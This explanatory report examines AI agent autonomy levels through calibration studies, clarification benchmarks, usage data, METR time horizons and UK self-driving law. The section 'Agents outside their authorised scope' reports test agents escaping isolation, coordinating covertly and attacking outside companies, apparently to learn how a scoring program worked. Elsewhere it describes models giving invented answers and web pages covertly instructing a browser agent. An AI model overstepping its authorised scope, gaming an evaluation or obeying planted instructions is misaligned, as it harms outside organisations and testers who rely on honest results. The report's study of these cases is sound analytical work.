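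In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python problems, then had them attempt the problems separately. They switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a problem before stating their confidence. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from ones they would not (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two apart, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

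They then tested the models with money at stake. In each trial, a model received nine offers of work in turn, and it earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. It could do about half the tasks, so accepting everything or nothing would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer. The model could review its earlier results before each decision.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting most offers and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Its confidence had ranked the tasks slightly better than chance from the start, but it became stricter about which to accept, much like the keeper raising the threshold to 98.5 per cent. All the models remained overconfident, even when given a list of their own failures.

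Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated confidence, and that bad decisions came mainly from overconfident estimates. They had no human comparison for these tasks, but they cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues in which models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures. Compared with human performance, an AUROC somewhat above 0.5 is not as bad as it looks.

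Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 much longer tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changes to about four files. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance of success, either beforehand with access to the existing code or afterwards with access to the finished changes.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
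|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

At the keeper's prices, an agent that relied on Gemini's estimates before starting would almost never ask. Its failures on 100 such tasks would cost about 7,800 euros, compared with 1,000 for asking every time.

The unadjusted estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini and Claude all had worse Brier scores than if each model's average success rate had been used as the prediction for every task. GPT-5.2-Codex completes 35 per cent of these tasks, so predicting 35 per cent for each would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23 (lower is better). The best of its own estimates scored 0.31.

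All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than after it, even though the later copy had more information. In one task, a copy gave a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand, on the grounds that probably no one could find the exact name of a browser setting without an outside reference. A copy that saw the finished code gave 82 per cent because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences could be due to chance. Even Claude's 0.64 has a margin of error from 0.49 to 0.78.

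Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its confidence. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so calibration improved but discrimination did not. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates cut the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad code, which suggests the search found some real problems, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

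### Confidence during a long task

An agent that can't predict a failure might still recognise one as it develops. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by asking ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about each task. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it.

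Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent three-quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate. It fell for successes and failures alike, so the drop did not help identify the failures. The two experiments used different models, tasks and setups, any of which could explain the opposite trends. Confidence did not become a reliable warning of failure in either experiment.

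Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested research tasks, in which an agent searches the web for an answer that is hard to find. Five models made eight attempts at each of 646 questions and gave their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90 per cent of the way, but it reached 0.85 at the end, far above anything in the coding experiments.

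They think this happens because agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, 87 per cent of attempts contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5. One agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four searches. The fourth search combined the clues in a new way and led to the right man, and the agent finished at 95 per cent. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 60 per cent would have interrupted the person overseeing it just as it was about to succeed.

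The high AUROC at the end may depend on the kind of task. An agent can check a name against the clues in the question, but code that looks right may still fail tests the agent has never seen.

A late warning is still useful if the agent has done nothing irreversible before it. An email assistant can write a reply, assess it, and then decide whether to send it or show it to the keeper. Li and colleagues similarly recommend letting a research agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. This doesn't work for an agent that deletes files or pays bills along the way.

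### Questions without an answer

No amount of skill is enough when a question has no answer or leaves out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who knows the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give. The right response is to ask how much the dog weighs, or at least to say that the answer depends on its weight.

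Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, combined 20 sets of questions, which together include more than 35,000 that models should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and some are too vague. The team made others by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

The test covered twenty models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They were usually right when they declined to answer, but they often answered when they should have declined. In terms of handovers, both *f* and *h* were low. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters did hardly better than the one with 8 billion.

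Training models to reason made matters worse. Two models trained this way declined to answer 24 per cent less often, on average, than the versions without that training. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts about the missing information, but the final answer gave an invented figure with no caveat. Allowing more reasoning generally improved accuracy on the answerable questions but reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain more often.

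These models are now old. The results are also approximate, because a small language model judged which responses counted as declining, and it agreed with human judges 88 per cent of the time. But the experiment shows that a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at declining those it can't solve.

### Noticing a gap in the instructions

Coding agents face a similar problem when a customer leaves something out. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that good models can do, half programming and half writing database queries, and introduced three to five gaps into each. A database task might require the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick", or refer to schools in northern California but name southern ones. The agent could use a tool to question another language model, which played the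 part of a person and supplied the missing detail only if the question was about one of the gaps.

The agents had to find most of the gaps while working. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the description of a database task, and not the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

| Model | Queries passed, full information | Queries passed, had to ask | Code passed, full information | Code passed, had to ask | Gaps found (queries / code) |
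|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% | 14% / 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% | 23% / 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% | 59% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% | 61% / 35% |

A pass means at least one success in three attempts. The fall in pass rates somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that has a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only about 14 per cent of the time. The last column better measures how often agents notice that something is missing, but even by that measure, no model found more than 36 per cent of the gaps in programming tasks.

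Asking about everything would not help either. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant, in a score called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of gaps found, and precision is the share of questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, scores about 15 per cent. The highest score was 57.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6 on queries.

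The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and instead went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini found many of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions there were irrelevant. Claude often explored at length without taking the decisive step.

Other recent tests make it clearer to the agent that it should ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) removes the goal or a necessary condition from a coding task and tells the agent to ask about anything ambiguous. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives the agent the role of a freelancer who questions a client before writing any code, and in *Asking What Matters* (2026) the agent also questions a simulated user before it starts. These tests are good for studying which questions are worth asking, but less informative about whether an agent would stop halfway through a job because it had noticed a problem.

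Noticing a gap in instructions is also a different skill from recognising a gap in one's own ability. A programmer may know exactly how good she is and still overlook that "quick" is undefined in her instructions. An agent needs both skills to hand over reliably, so HiL-Bench is good evidence about handovers but only indirect evidence about how well agents know their own abilities.

### What newer models and training change

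Models have not reliably gained self-knowledge as they became more capable. Of the model families that Barkan and colleagues tested, only Claude did. Scores on HiL-Bench suggest faster progress. Scale Labs, run by the company that built the benchmark, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. These figures may not use the same measure as the table above, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But all three exceed the original study's best Ask-F1 score, best pass rate with questions and largest share of gaps found.

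Researchers have also trained models to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a reward at the end for the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and passed more of the tasks it had not seen before. Training only on database queries also improved its questions about programming, and training only on programming improved its questions about database queries, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

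Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether it would finish text-based household chores, adventure games and online shopping tasks. At every step the model stated its confidence, and its reward, based on the Brier score, was higher the closer that confidence came to the final outcome. On recorded attempts, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

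Attempt length explains some of that gain. Long attempts fail more often, so a formula that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of about 0.8 or more on all three kinds of task. After Hathidara removed this effect, the trained model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained one was close to chance. Training on the shopping task without rewarding accurate confidence left the AUROC at 0.56, so practice alone did little to teach the model when it would fail.

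When the model practised household chores live, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Its discrimination in the first few steps improved much less, by 0.05 to 0.10. It had learned mainly to recognise which tasks were too hard for it, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The keeper would need only the first skill to hand over a lawyer's letter at the outset, but she would need the second to catch an ordinary reply that had gone wrong.

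### Missing or unreliable?

If models had no self-model, their confidence would be unrelated to their success, and the AUROC would stay near 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro came close to that on long coding tasks. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better, and so did the five research models by the time they had finished. Overall, the results suggest that models have an unreliable self-model rather than none, and that its quality varies a great deal between models and tasks.

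Some agents also fail to use what they have noticed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still not decline to answer it. In the HiL-Bench study, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Similarly, the OpenClaw agent could explain the danger of its background programs only when someone asked. A scaffold that prompts an agent before risky steps could also require it to estimate its chance of success and force a handover when the estimate is low. The contract experiment is mildly encouraging, because the models had to state their confidence each time and mostly acted on it.

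If L3 requires reliable handovers, an unreliable self-model is still enough to keep an agent at L2. How reliable the self-model must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the keeper's assistant asked no needless questions and caught 61 per cent of the 30 tasks it couldn't do, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the database tasks. Its questions would cost 183 euros and its failures 1,170, a total of 1,353 euros, compared with the 1,000 she would pay if it asked about everything. It would have to catch at least 74 per cent for her to save money by letting it decide when to ask. If a failure cost only 20 euros, as it might with newsletters, the same assistant would cost her 417 euros, and she could reasonably let it decide.

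## What agents in use did in 2025 and 2026

The keeper could let an assistant with an unreliable self-model decide when to ask, as long as its mistakes did little harm. Programmers make a similar choice whenever they start a coding agent, and the company that runs the agent can see what they choose.

### How much freedom programmers give an agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) draws on two sets of records. One covers whole sessions in Claude Code. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic could see each of these calls and its context, but could not link the calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

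By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can set it to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 per cent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did it more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

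Anthropic thinks that people at first check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, and once they have experience, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures could also mean that some experienced users approve everything without looking, while others watch closely and interrupt often. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more correction.

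A product therefore has no single level. By default, Claude Code plans like an agent at a high Feng level but needs approvals like one at Feng L1. With automatic approval, it comes close to Feng L5, except that the user can redirect it as well as switch it off. Anthropic likewise describes autonomy as resulting from the model, the user and the product together.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds that hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and the software around the model mattered too. The 99.9th percentile has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled in about six weeks. A later Anthropic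 report, on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that users averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

People also supervised much of what other companies' agents did. About 73 per cent of the agents' tool calls seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But people were involved in only 67 per cent of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people check least often on the jobs that agents are most likely to get wrong. The true rates of human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

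Claude also scored these actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting someone to urgent business messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Although some of the actions may have been simulations, these rough scores show why an autonomy level is a poor substitute for a risk rating.

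### When the agent stops itself

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent first agrees on a plan with the user, can also cause stops.

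The warning is important because an agent that asks more questions on hard tasks may be making more necessary handovers, more unnecessary ones, or both. An agent's reasons for stopping are therefore more informative than how often it stops.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Could it have continued without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Yes, by choosing one itself |
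| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Sometimes, by guessing |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes, by guessing |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | Usually not |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | Only if no setting required approval |

The last column is an interpretation. As with the agent that repaired the booking site, a question is evidence of Mirsky L3 only if the agent could have continued without asking. Claude Code often asks such questions, so at least sometimes it decides when to return control to a person. If L3 requires only that an agent be allowed to make that decision, Claude Code has reached it.

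The competence reading is harder to satisfy. The five reasons in the table account for 92 per cent of stops, and none of them is that the task is beyond the agent's ability. Some stops may still have had that cause, since an agent that offers two approaches might doubt that it can carry out either. But most of the questions seem to be about what the user wants or what the agent has not been told.

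In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Some of these were probably missed handovers, in which the person noticed a gap before the agent asked about it. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. The study does not count the occasions when neither side noticed a problem, so it cannot show what share of the needed handovers took place.

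Anthropic writes that Claude "limits its own autonomy" by asking questions, but adds in a footnote that asking is itself a form of agency. Feng's and Mirsky's scales differ in the same way, so asking a good question lowers an agent's level on Feng's scale and raises it on Mirsky's.

### Thirty products on Feng's scale

Claude Code is one product, and mostly programmers use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, describes 30 widely used agents as they were on 31 December 2025. It uses the scale of user roles that Feng co-wrote. The team worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

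| Type of product | Number | Typical Feng level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | Perplexity: L2 for ordinary use, L5 for its "Deep Research" mode |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | Perplexity Comet: L4 to L5; ChatGPT Atlas: L2 to L4 |
| Business agents, while someone is designing them | 13 | L1 to L2 | Salesforce: L1 |
| The same business agents, once in use | 13 | L3 to L5 | Salesforce: L3; HubSpot Breeze: L5 |

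Business agents are more autonomous in use than during design. An employee who builds one chooses its triggers, actions and restrictions step by step, sometimes with AI suggestions. Once the agent is running, a new email or a change in a database can start it with nobody involved. If the keeper built her email assistant this way, she would work with it at Feng L1 for an afternoon and then leave it running at L5 for a year.

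A chat assistant can change level within one conversation. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4, and it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for an order. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise which requests will lead to actions outside the chat. They report that Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has no such approval step and keeps going once it has started. In 2025, security researchers found several ways for a web page to covertly give Comet instructions.

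Because the team relied on documents, its levels describe how the products are supposed to work. That follows Feng and colleagues' definition, and SAE International assigns levels to cars in much the same way. But nobody ran the test that Feng and colleagues had proposed, in which an agent gets more and more help until it succeeds. Comet's high level therefore shows that it proceeds without its user, but not whether it can succeed without her help.

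The scale does not fit every product. At L5, the highest level of Feng's scale, the user can still shut the agent down, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, including HubSpot Breeze. There may be an undocumented way, and on some business platforms users can only stop every agent at once. But a user with no way to stop the agent would have less control than at L5.

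Even specialists find it hard to convert one scale into another. To enter the Index, an agent had to do most tasks independently and rely on a person only for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues took that wording from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of level A.3 but matched it to L2 on Feng's scale, where the user and the agent share the work.

Companies publish much less about safety than about features, so a buyer can usually find out that a browser agent will act alone but not how often it goes wrong when it does. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, but companies have disclosed safety tests of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of those 13. Of the 30 agents, 23 have no public record of testing by outsiders.

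### Levels from code and from test results

Cihon and colleagues inspected the code of ten AutoGen applications, so they did not have to rely on the makers' descriptions. They scored each application as low, middle or high on five attributes, two concerning its possible impact and three concerning oversight. Three researchers scored the applications separately and then agreed on a result.

| Attribute | What the highest score means | Applications with that score | Agreement |
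|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | It can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Its agents can go on interacting without limit | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Its agents never consult the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | It keeps no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Overall it was 0.64, which is fairly good agreement. It was lowest for the most basic question, what the application can do, because developers often add their own tools, which an inspector has to find and understand. The raters also had trouble deciding whether a log that only a programmer would read lets the user see what is going on.

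Two applications, Letta and Langflow, got the highest score on everything except observability. Separate scores are more useful than a single number, for the same reason that Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions. If a user learned that her assistant could run any code and never consulted her, she could limit the code it runs, require it to consult her, or do both. The method also avoids the expense and risk of running the agent. But the code only shows which questions the agent is required to ask. When asking is left to the model, an inspector cannot tell from the code whether the agent will consult the user at the right time.

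Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured results instead. They define an agent's autonomy as the most complex kind of task that it completes from start to finish with an acceptable success rate. If $SR(k)$ is the success rate on tasks of complexity $k$, and $H$ is the rate that the user requires, then

$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k : SR(k) \ge H\}$$

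To measure a task's complexity, the researchers took records of agents at work, grouped the clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a presentation, and counted the smallest of these steps. As a check, they had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, and it judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6 per cent of cases.

Their system can then advise a user on how much to delegate. Suppose someone wants an agent to program a learning algorithm and requires an 80 per cent chance of success. Based on the records, the whole job is probably too complex, so the system recommends splitting it into smaller pieces for the agent.

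Success rates fell sharply as tasks grew more complex, even in software engineering, where agents do best. Most other fields had hardly any test tasks with more than six steps, so nobody knows how agents would do on longer ones. The 43 sets of test tasks that Wang and colleagues examined are heavily weighted towards computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of American workers. About 70 per cent of legal work is digital, but only 0.3 per cent of the test examples are legal, so they provide little evidence of how well agents do such work.

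The formula also assumes that an agent that can handle complex tasks can handle simple ones. Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to look up information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Suppose a user requires a success rate of 80 per cent, and an agent succeeds at 70 per cent of two-step tasks and 82 per cent of five-step tasks. The formula gives it an autonomy level of 5, even though it falls short of the requirement on two-step tasks.

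The larger difficulty is that this measure is named for autonomy but measures capability. An agent that can do five-step tasks gets the same level whether its owner approves every step or leaves it unsupervised. The test that Feng and colleagues proposed also measures what an agent can do without help.

### Why a time horizon is not an autonomy level

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. The length is the time that a human expert would need, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for five hours, although people often read it that way.

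METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half.

In January 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in its table. In May, it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of the report on that work (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the models' capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

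These figures have wide margins of error. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, or about 12 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. It warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices because the best models could do nearly all the tasks.

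Time horizons are a somewhat uneven unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizon measures capability, and better measurements would not make it an autonomy level. Every model is tested under the same conditions, with no person to help and nothing at stake, so autonomy is the same for all of them. The owner of a model with a 16-hour horizon can still make it wait for approval after every click.

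The horizon can help the owner decide how much autonomy to give, but a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for that decision. At the keeper's prices, her assistant should act alone only if its chance of success is at least 90 per cent. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 90 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 1 hour 47 minutes or less. That is optimistic for her assistant, because METR's tasks, unlike her emails, are mostly software tasks with clear goals.

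This weakens Anthropic's conclusion that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic reached it by comparing METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, though it acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things. In addition, a model that fails half the time cannot really handle such tasks alone. Data on Anthropic's own staff support the conclusion better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic sells the product.

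OpenAI's figures for real work are lower than METR's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents succeeded about half the time on jobs of two or three hours, far short of the 16 hours that METR had reported for another company's model in May. Success also varied with the kind of work, as agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

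In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue more broadly that METR's tasks are too tidy, because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that real work is messier. The size of the gap supports him, although OpenAI's tasks, models and estimates of human time all differ from METR's. It is less clear that progress at work is slow, since the success rate on the group of shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

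METR's November results are consistent with his argument about tidiness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a very long time horizon on software tasks can therefore still be poor at work that depends on judgement, such as deciding when to involve a person.

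### Agents outside their authorised scope

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their case against fully autonomous agents. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills, but nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it published a technical report on the incident in August.

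METR published the findings of its independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers.

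Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Its staff were already putting more work into safety and alignment, and OpenAI reports that this increase sped up significantly after it responded to the incident.

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models reached real targets. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of them had breached three organisations during evaluations that people had configured wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. Part of the fault in such cases lies with whoever configured the evaluation. An agent may have no way to tell a real company from a simulated one if its instructions treat both as part of the exercise.

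A simulation avoids that ambiguity because the testers control every target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

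The newer model overstepped more than four times as often by this count, but that figure depends on both how often a model attempts such an attack and how often it succeeds. If both models made equally many attempts, the more skilful one would still complete more attacks. The number of attempts would better measure how far each model respected its assignment.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

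All these cases come from tests, some designed to bring out hacking skills, so they cannot show how often an agent oversteps in an office. Anthropic's usage figures are more reassuring about ordinary work, but they come from one company's customers and end in early 2026, before these incidents. They are also averages over millions of actions, which 700 agents acting together would hardly affect.

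### What level is a break-in?

The Hugging Face attack seems at first to fit Mirsky's L4, where an agent disobeys by breaking a constraint. In 2025, Mirsky called such disobedience uncommon and thought that the technology of the time could not deliberate long enough for it. A year later, hundreds of agents crossed a boundary together over three days. If breaking a constraint were enough for L4, her assessment would already be out of date.

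But intelligent disobedience has to serve the person's goal or safety. OpenAI's testers wanted to find out how well the agents could hack. An agent that discovers how the scoring works may get a higher score, but the testers then learn less from that score. If METR is right about the purpose of the attack, the agents pursued a higher score at the expense of the testers' goal. That purpose alone doesn't show whether the agents misunderstood what the testers wanted or had enough information to understand it and acted against it anyway.

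Mirsky's levels also describe how an agent usually works. In about 70 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, Astra did not complete an attack outside its assignment. An agent does not reach a higher level by sometimes breaking its limits for no purpose its user would accept. Similarly, a car at SAE Level 2 does not reach Level 4 because it happens to stay on the road when its driver falls asleep.

The L2 label fits no better, because Shapira and colleagues based it on agents' poor self-models. Breaking into a company takes considerable competence, and an accurate self-model would have shown that OpenAI's agents could do it. An agent could have perfect calibration and discrimination and still attack the wrong target because it doesn't stay within its permissions.

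These two kinds of limit usually coincide for cars. A car usually drives worse outside its operational design domain, such as in snow or on a road without markings, so a system that detects the end of its domain also detects the point where it becomes unreliable. An agent, however, can work as well just outside its authorised scope as inside it. When it does, the agent can't tell from growing difficulty that it has left that scope, and its owner can't tell from poor results.

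The attack does not affect the level on Feng's scale, because an evaluation that runs without anyone taking part is close to Feng L5 whatever the agents do in it. Feng and colleagues warned against L5 but made an exception for sealed environments. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, yet they reached one another and then an outside company. The exception is still reasonable, but somebody has to show that the environment will contain the particular agents inside it, and that gets harder as agents get better at breaking into systems.

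## Autonomy levels in rules and standards for agents (2024 to 2026)

A regulator could use an autonomy level to decide which agents may go into use, an insurer to decide who should pay after an accident, and a company to decide who must approve an agent and how often to check on it. Each of these uses requires a level that someone can verify and that doesn't change from day to day. British law on self-driving cars, which researchers have used as a model for agents, assigns these duties without numbered levels.

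### Roles instead of numbers

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. It lets the government authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". The makers must intend a feature of the vehicle to drive while nobody watches the road, and the feature must be able to do so safely and legally. Unlike an SAE level, which depends on design alone, the test also covers competence in the places and circumstances listed in the authorisation.

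Each authorisation names a company as the "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The authorisation also states whether a feature works with a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. If a feature works without one, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

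The Act's provisions on authorisation and the user-in-charge do not mention SAE levels, and commentators disagree about how the two systems correspond. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, associates the Act with SAE Levels 3 to 5. According to vLex's *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*, the proposals that preceded the Act treat SAE Level 3 as assisted driving, in which the person remains a driver. The two systems are hard to match partly because J3016 lets a Level 3 car rely on its user to take over, while the Act requires the government to aim for cars that cope safely if the user doesn't. A car that stops by itself, as UN Regulation No. 157 requires, could meet that aim, but one that does only what J3016 requires might not.

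### One crash, before and after the handover

Suppose the guesthouse keeper is answering email in an authorised car as it approaches roadworks, and at some point the car hits a parked maintenance van. The Act calls the car's request for her to take over a "transition demand" and the time she has to respond the "transition period". Under Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), her legal position depends on when the crash happens.

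If it happens before any demand, she has committed no offence arising from the way the car drove. The company is responsible for how the car drove, and the government can suspend the authorisation. The same applies if the car never detected the roadworks and so never issued a demand for her to take over. The Act therefore makes the company, not the person relying on the car, responsible when a car fails to detect that it has reached its limits.

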